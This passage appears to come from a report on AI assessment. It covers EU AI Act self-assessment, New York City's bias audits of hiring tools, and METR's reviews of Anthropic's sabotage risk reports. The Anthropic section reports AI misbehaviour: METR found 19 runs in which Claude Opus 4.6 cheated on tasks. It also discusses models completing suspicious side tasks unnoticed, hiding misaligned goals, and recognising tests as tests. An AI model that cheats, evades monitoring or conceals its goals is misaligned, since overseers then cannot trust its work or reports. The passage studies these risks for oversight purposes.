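The conflict of interest in self-assessment applies here too. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only a single check of the quality management system, while a notified body working under Annex VII has to return. They think a single check is a serious weakness because some AI systems continue to learn, and others are so opaque that one inspection reveals little. A CV tool could become more biased as recruiters' choices feed back into it. An assessor would then need to visit repeatedly to find out whether the company notices and corrects such changes.

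The Act requires the developer of the CV tool to monitor it, so the complaint is that no outsider routinely checks whether the developer does. All four of these critics write in their own names, but they work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves the organisations that would get more work if third-party assessment expanded. Their technical point still seems right.

Defenders of self-declaration can point to decades of EU product law. Legislators choose from eight standard procedures, ranging from a check by the manufacturer alone to close supervision by a notified body. They are supposed to pick the least burdensome one that suits the product and its dangers. Manufacturers already declare the conformity of many ordinary products themselves, and they remain liable for defects whether or not a product has a CE mark.

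This comparison is less convincing for hiring tools than for phone chargers. When a charger overheats, its owner notices and can complain. An applicant rejected by a biased tool gets the same email as other rejected applicants, and can't tell from one rejection whether the tool treats women or older people worse. Checks after the sale therefore depend heavily on monitoring by the developer and employer, or on an authority testing the tool without waiting for complaints.

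Cost and capacity are better arguments for the Act's approach, at least for now. Lawmakers justified the Omnibus partly by saying that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, and compulsory outside assessment would add to the cost, especially for small developers. There may also be too few qualified assessors. If every hiring, education and credit system needed a notified body in December 2027, developers could face long queues, and the bodies would be tempted to hurry or to hire people who know little about AI. The preamble to the 2024 Act similarly says that because certifiers' experience is mostly in product safety, it is appropriate to limit third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase".

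The Act also lets the Commission end that phase by extending all or part of Annex VII to hiring and the other uses that developers now assess themselves. This does not require a new law, but Parliament or the member states can block it by objecting. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence about self-assessment until developers have been doing it for some time after December 2027.

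## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen people for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The EU AI Act will let developers of such software assess the software themselves. In New York, however, the employer chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether its software needs an audit.

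The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote two drafts of the detailed rules before adopting a final version in April 2023. It began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies, which are the deployers. It covers jobs done at least part-time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs associated with an office there. Developers have no duties under the law, mainly because most of them are outside the city's jurisdiction.

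An employer needs an audit if it uses a tool at any stage of hiring or promotion, including initial CV screening. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's 2023 FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the law does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because they have not yet applied for a specific job.

The law covers a hiring tool only if it produces a score, ranking, category or recommendation and a computer worked out at least some of the weights behind it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this exempts a tool whose weights people set by hand, even if they set them in order to discriminate. Canada's Directive covers such tools.

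The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, if an employer combines the CV tool's score with an interview and a work sample, it needs an audit when the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not when each counts for a third. Applicants would hardly notice the difference, and only the employer knows the weights.

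### Who counts as an independent auditor

An independent auditor is a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. The rules disqualify anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The first draft of the rules would have let a company's own staff do the audit if they had not worked on the tool. An industry speaker at a hearing asked for that provision to be restored (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023, hearing transcript), but the final rules left it out.

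The department does not approve auditors, and the law requires no particular qualifications. A vendor can commission the audit and share it with its customers, so in practice the developer may choose the auditor. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Whether the employer or the developer hires them, these auditors are on the third of Ghanem and Al-Bander's four steps and face the pressure of being paid by the company they audit.

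The law gives the auditor no right of access, and its rules are precise only about the calculation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes to the next stage. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job:

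| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67 |
| Men | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.45 ÷ 0.45 = 1.00 |

Federal regulators have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not by itself make a tool illegal. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the tool. Discrimination laws still apply, however, and a rejected applicant could cite the figure in court.

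The city chose a definition of fairness, whereas ALTAI and the EU AI Act leave that choice to the developer. The city's definition compares selection rates without accounting for who is qualified. The first section's tool, which selected exactly the qualified applicants (25% of the women and 50% of the men), would have an impact ratio of 0.5 for women. A tool that picked people at random would have a ratio close to 1.0.

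If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This works badly for an employer that interviews only the top 5%. Women and men could be equally likely to score above the median even if men made up nearly all of the top 5%.

The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An example in the rules shows why the combinations matter. Women's ratio is 0.979 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. However, only 17 of the 2,571 applicants in the example are Native American women, and an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for such small groups can change a lot with a single selection, and one more would have raised this one to 0.90. But leaving these groups out also means the results may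 not show how the tool treats them.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers only one part of fairness. It doesn't have to cover age, disability, religion or pregnancy. It also leaves out the other trustworthiness criteria: safety, robustness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. It doesn't measure how well the tool predicts job performance either.

Pooling data can hide bias even in what the audit measures. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 20 women and 40 men for the first job, and 40 women and 20 men for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the merged data show 60 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men selected, which gives a ratio of 1.0 and shows no disparity.

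### What employers publish, and the fines

The employer must put a summary of the latest audit on its website, or link to one, before using the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It also includes the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must add the date it began using the tool.

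Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use a tool, and must say which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an accommodation, but the employer does not have to offer a human review unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

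The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fine applied per candidate, which would make the total far higher.

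### Why a missing audit is impossible to interpret

*Null Compliance* is also the main study of how many employers publish audits or notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking at its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked their findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

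The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had published audits, which may have raised the figure. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law, but the researchers explain why nobody can know. They give seven possible reasons for finding no audit or notice:

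- The employer doesn't use a hiring tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some employers that post no audit are following the law and others are breaking it, but outsiders can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

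The employers' replies suggest that the third reason is common. Of the 26 that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Lawyers quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* describe the same reasoning. Several clients of one lawyer put their audits aside after the final rules clarified how much weight a tool must carry for the law to apply, reasoning that their recruiters were sufficiently involved.

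These employers may be right, but a job applicant has no formal way to challenge the decision, and two employers can use the same tool and reach opposite conclusions. Under Canada's Directive, human involvement doesn't exempt a department.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, because a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and a discrimination case could cost much more than the city's fines. Several audit providers said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, even though auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line.

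### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees could describe what happens between an auditor and a client, which isn't in the published reports. But the sample is too small to show how common a problem is, and some of the auditors who had published reports declined to take part.

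The auditors interviewed disagreed about what independence requires. Many were auditing companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold those clients advice and saw no conflict in it, while others thought an auditor should only give a verdict. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. According to the interviews, some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, which the final rules do not allow.

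Access to data was a bigger practical problem. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the data and is not legally required to hand it over. Vendors worried about trade secrets and personal information, and non-disclosure agreements also hindered access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed.

The same auditor said the rules barely specify which data to use, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. The city forbids auditors to guess these, but interviewees said some still inferred them from names. One client with no data on gender assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly evenly split.

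### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city has no public repository of the audits. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of a particular tool and position. Three firms produced more than half of the reports.

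In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with *Null Compliance*, which found nine low ratios out of 386, because a single audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

The ratios are often unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the city's own example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but the sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and rise to 1.27 if it selected them all.

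Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed nothing about the tool. An auditor with too little real data may use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. Auditors did this in 16% of the reports. In at least one of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which would make almost any tool look fair. Another auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

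The yearly requirement also had limited effect. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but found 2024 successors for only 13. The employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using the tool, decided that the law didn't apply, or ignored it.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It asks people who complain to name the tool and describe any notice they received, but an applicant whose employer gave no notice is unlikely to know that the employer used one. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024. Gerchick and colleagues still knew of none in 2025.

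The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 cases, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same cases and found at least 17. This is the best evidence that the shortage of audits is partly due to employers breaking the law, although 32 cases are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

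The complaint system barely worked. The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place, so the small number of complaints is not evidence that applicants were satisfied.

### What the city has changed since

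The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is one of the three firms that produced most of the published audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. Levine can issue subpoenas, which could overcome null compliance by making an employer show how it uses a tool instead of just asserting that the law doesn't apply. But the department must divide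 its attention between hiring tools and other issues, including hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. None of these steps sets a pass mark, and employers still decide whether the audit rules cover their tools.

### What defenders say the law achieved

Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's aim but thought it worked poorly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Another said audits had got clients to write down how their AI systems worked and had given staff a vocabulary for discussing them. Auditors benefit from the law, so they have a reason to judge it favorably, but they also saw changes inside companies that outsiders could not see.

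*Null Compliance* criticizes the law but similarly suggests that it is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. The law has also made some information about these tools public, and without the published audits nobody could have documented their faults.

Some employers have stopped using the hiring tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service found others that avoided them because of the law. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the software, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

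## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Unlike an auditor in New York, an AI developer has no formula for the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, so a developer that thinks the chance is small has to argue for it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this in long documents it calls risk reports. They cover how its models could cause catastrophic harm, what evidence suggests they won't, and how well its safeguards would work if the models tried. The reports are self-assessments, but since 2025 Anthropic has also shown its arguments and some of the confidential evidence to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and METR has published its criticisms.

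### Who writes a risk report, and who decides

Risk reports are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. Four researchers wrote the first one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), to practice for requirements the policy might later impose. Two others, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published alongside a review by METR. The internal reviewers belong to a team that stress-tests the company's safety work, but they are still Anthropic employees.

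The policy now has rules for these reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent changes to the dates a report covers, the handling of redactions, and the governance and review of reports. Anthropic also changed two of the thresholds it measures its models against, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The August report covers some unreleased models as well as released ones. It also includes Claude's review of the argument on misalignment, which is hard to count as independent because the argument is about whether Claude can be trusted.

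Anthropic sets the criteria, writes the argument and decides how to act on it. It does not need METR's approval to train or release a model. In 2025 its Responsible Scaling Officer approved those decisions, while OpenAI's leaders made theirs on the advice of an internal safety group.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board and have some distance from its management, can request an external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not done so and urges it to request one next time.

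It is also unclear what would happen after a damning risk report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that the third version of the policy abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, a damning report would embarrass the company but not oblige it to stop.

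### The 2025 pilot

The pilot report covered the risk of what Anthropic calls sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This is the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model skewing the company's safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. The company argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

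METR began its review on 20 August 2025 with the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what METR asked for next.

A reviewer who reads only what a company provides can miss what the company leaves out. To reduce this problem, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its agreement would depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. For example, METR wanted confirmation that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason its test results might mislead. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and got permission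 to interview staff who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The public can read the checklist but not the answers.

Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The pressure matters because Anthropic relies partly on this reasoning to spot trouble, and if training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the reasoning becomes worse evidence about what the model is doing.

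METR could not check everything in this way. When it asked how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, Anthropic shared its estimates and some of the method behind them, but METR says it could not directly verify the numbers.

METR judged each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the evidence was clear and reasonably complete, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR believed the claim. It graded its objections as "minor" if they were very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if they created real uncertainty about a claim but did not change the conclusion, and "critical" if they were likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

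METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much could be learned from Opus 4's written reasoning and its behaviour in tests. METR thought the model could in theory act on bad motives without stating them in its reasoning, and might recognise some tests as tests. It still considered serious misalignment unlikely, because of experience with previous models and because Opus 4 was not very capable. The second reason would be weaker for a more capable model.

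Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR looked at how much had been redacted, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were accurate, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The cuts were fairly small and covered technical details of training, differences between models, and the status of internal research. METR thought they were justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. The published report includes more about this as a result.

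Anthropic revised its report several times during METR's review. METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of the review, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published one. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic fixed more problems than the drop in totals suggests.

### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the five passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public and a draft of the internal review. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

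Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used to train the model for any that might reward seeking power, and METR thought the report contained too little detail about the scan. In reply, Anthropic shared more of the results. It also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and said that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

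Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. In a later reply to METR, it said that the experiments behind this result had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the report's other experiments.

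METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was less convinced by one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain". It suspected that the model could tell that many test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour.

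METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models, so this is only weak evidence that the newer one cheats more. Still, METR argued that if Anthropic's assessment had missed mild misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse.

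Anthropic's 2025 report relied partly on the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. METR also objected that the new report left out this assumption, and wanted it restored. If another developer did use Claude at scale and had weaker safeguards, a misaligned model would have more opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic.

METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody has such evidence when a company is deciding whether to release a model, which is when an outside opinion could prevent the most harm.

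METR accepted all five of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety as the reason for the fifth, though METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have described the fifth better. METR thought publishing the redacted text would have had downsides for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private correspondence, which included the problems with the side-task experiments.

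Anthropic revised the report and sent METR the new version on 3 March. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, then published reviews of both versions on 12 March. It recommends reading the review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This is sensible, because the later review shows how good the report was after outsiders had corrected it, which is little evidence of how well Anthropic assesses itself without them.

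### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included a section on another danger, that AI could automate research and development, particularly research on AI itself. METR began reviewing that section on 6 March. Anthropic supplied a confidential supplement containing an internal review, some results from monitoring whether its research was speeding up, and the questions from a staff survey.

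Anthropic based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 already did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show the model's limits. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the employees thought so, and concluded that the model could not automate AI research. Because it used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it also concluded that the risk from automated research in general was very low.

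METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

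The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees were told at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs into a decision about a danger threshold. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all.

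The result that none of the 16 thought so also came after follow-up conversations. Three employees first answered that a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the others, to clarify their answers. It then said that the five either had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

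METR then discovered that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted that person as a no, reasoning that the employee "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026), the summary of the original review, treats this miscount as a significant issue. In fact, 15 employees gave the low answer and one did not answer directly. The correction changes the numbers very little, but these answers were the report's main evidence, and it took an outsider with access to the correspondence to find the mistake.

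METR's more basic objection was that AI might speed research up enormously even if it could not fully automate it. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. A survey about replacing researchers would not rule this out.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its reasons came mostly from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it substantially automating any risky field of science. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence to rely on.

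The section had no marked redactions for METR to judge, although much of the evidence behind it was private. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of that evidence. METR again wrote two reviews, which came out on 8 May. The second assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey count, and leaves out that issue and a minor one.

### Reviewing an argument and answering the question

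The May review shows the limits of criticising somebody else's argument. A reviewer can find flaws in an argument whose conclusion is still true, or miss the flaw in a persuasive argument for a false conclusion. To estimate the risk, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the argument. The reviewer also has to choose what evidence to look for, and a company defending its own conclusion may never look for some of it.

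METR's work on the August 2026 Risk Report included both kinds of assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is based only on the internal version of the report. The three METR researchers who wrote it call it "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

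On 5 November METR published two documents on automated research, both drawing on much better access to Anthropic's data. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), is another review of part of Anthropic's report. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, roughly the usual gap between major new models, so even a careful review may describe models that the company has already replaced.

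The disagreement was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

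The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out, which makes the omission a better argument for giving reviewers the private version than any of the small redactions in the earlier reports.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), starts from the question of how much AI is accelerating research at the company and gives METR's own answer. This is the stronger kind of assessment, because Anthropic's argument no longer determines what the assessor looks at. But it depends even more on confidential evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

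METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that another expert might have interpreted differently.

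### What Anthropic could do to the reviews

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement in exchange for access, so Anthropic read its reviews before publication. Anthropic's rights over the text, and the effects of those rights, varied by review.

| METR's document | Anthropic's rights before publication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | To check the text, on an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | No changes |
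| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | To redact sensitive information, and to veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training |
| Review of the section on automated research, May 2026 | Same as March | No redactions |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October 2026 | To redact any part, and to veto the whole review | No redactions, some minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
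| Second review on automated research, November 2026 | To redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Independent assessment, November 2026 | Same as the other November document | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A veto is more worrying than a redaction because readers can see that a passage is missing but may never learn that the company blocked a review. Anthropic reduced this risk in the spring by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have asked why if no review had followed. METR called the veto a feature of a pilot process and said it wanted Anthropic to have only the right to redact in future. When METR described the terms in November, it mentioned only redaction.

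In every case, METR says that Anthropic's checks did not change its conclusions or that it could state its main conclusions freely. The veto may still have influenced the reviews even if Anthropic never used it, because a reviewer who knows the company can block publication has a reason to soften the text beforehand. There is no direct evidence that METR did this, and its May review is fairly critical.

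### Whether METR is independent enough

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot assessments of this kind. According to METR, these companies have also provided access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Most of METR's budget presumably comes from elsewhere. In August 2026, it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But an evaluator can't do much without access to the models, and the companies can withdraw that access.

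Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or malicious actors. It addresses this by letting outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (see the next section).

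*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

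The last point is right about the reviews described here. Anthropic decided what METR could see, could veto most of the reviews, and was free to ignore the recommendations. METR therefore falls short of the fourth and most independent step on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The effect of the social ties is harder to assess. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk every time, which could be because its reviewers had too many friends at the company or because they were honest and the risk really was low. METR's detailed criticism counts in its favour, as does its decision to recommend the harsher version of each review it published in two versions, though nobody has yet seen it tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous.

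Even a fully independent reviewer would have trouble checking companies' claims about risk. Cotra (2026) argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, there are no settled ways to measure the danger, and companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove.

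In February, METR asked Anthropic to state what a model would have to be able to do to carry out sabotage, ideally in a testable form. METR dropped that complaint after Anthropic revised the report, but still found few testable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. METR also had no independent standard for deciding when a risk is "very low", whereas an accountant can check a company's figures against accounting standards that the company didn't write.

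## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's. The evaluator can check an odd number in a report by opening the records behind it or asking the engineer who produced it. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it mostly read what the company sent and then asked for more. Anthropic gave a METR team embedded access in October 2026, and OpenAI signed more limited agreements with four organisations in November.

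### Testing a finished model from outside

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, which lets a program send a model questions and receive its answers. They usually got access shortly before release and tested the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the company planned to sell. Apollo Research, a lab that studies scheming (an AI model secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend), describes three shortcomings of such tests in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

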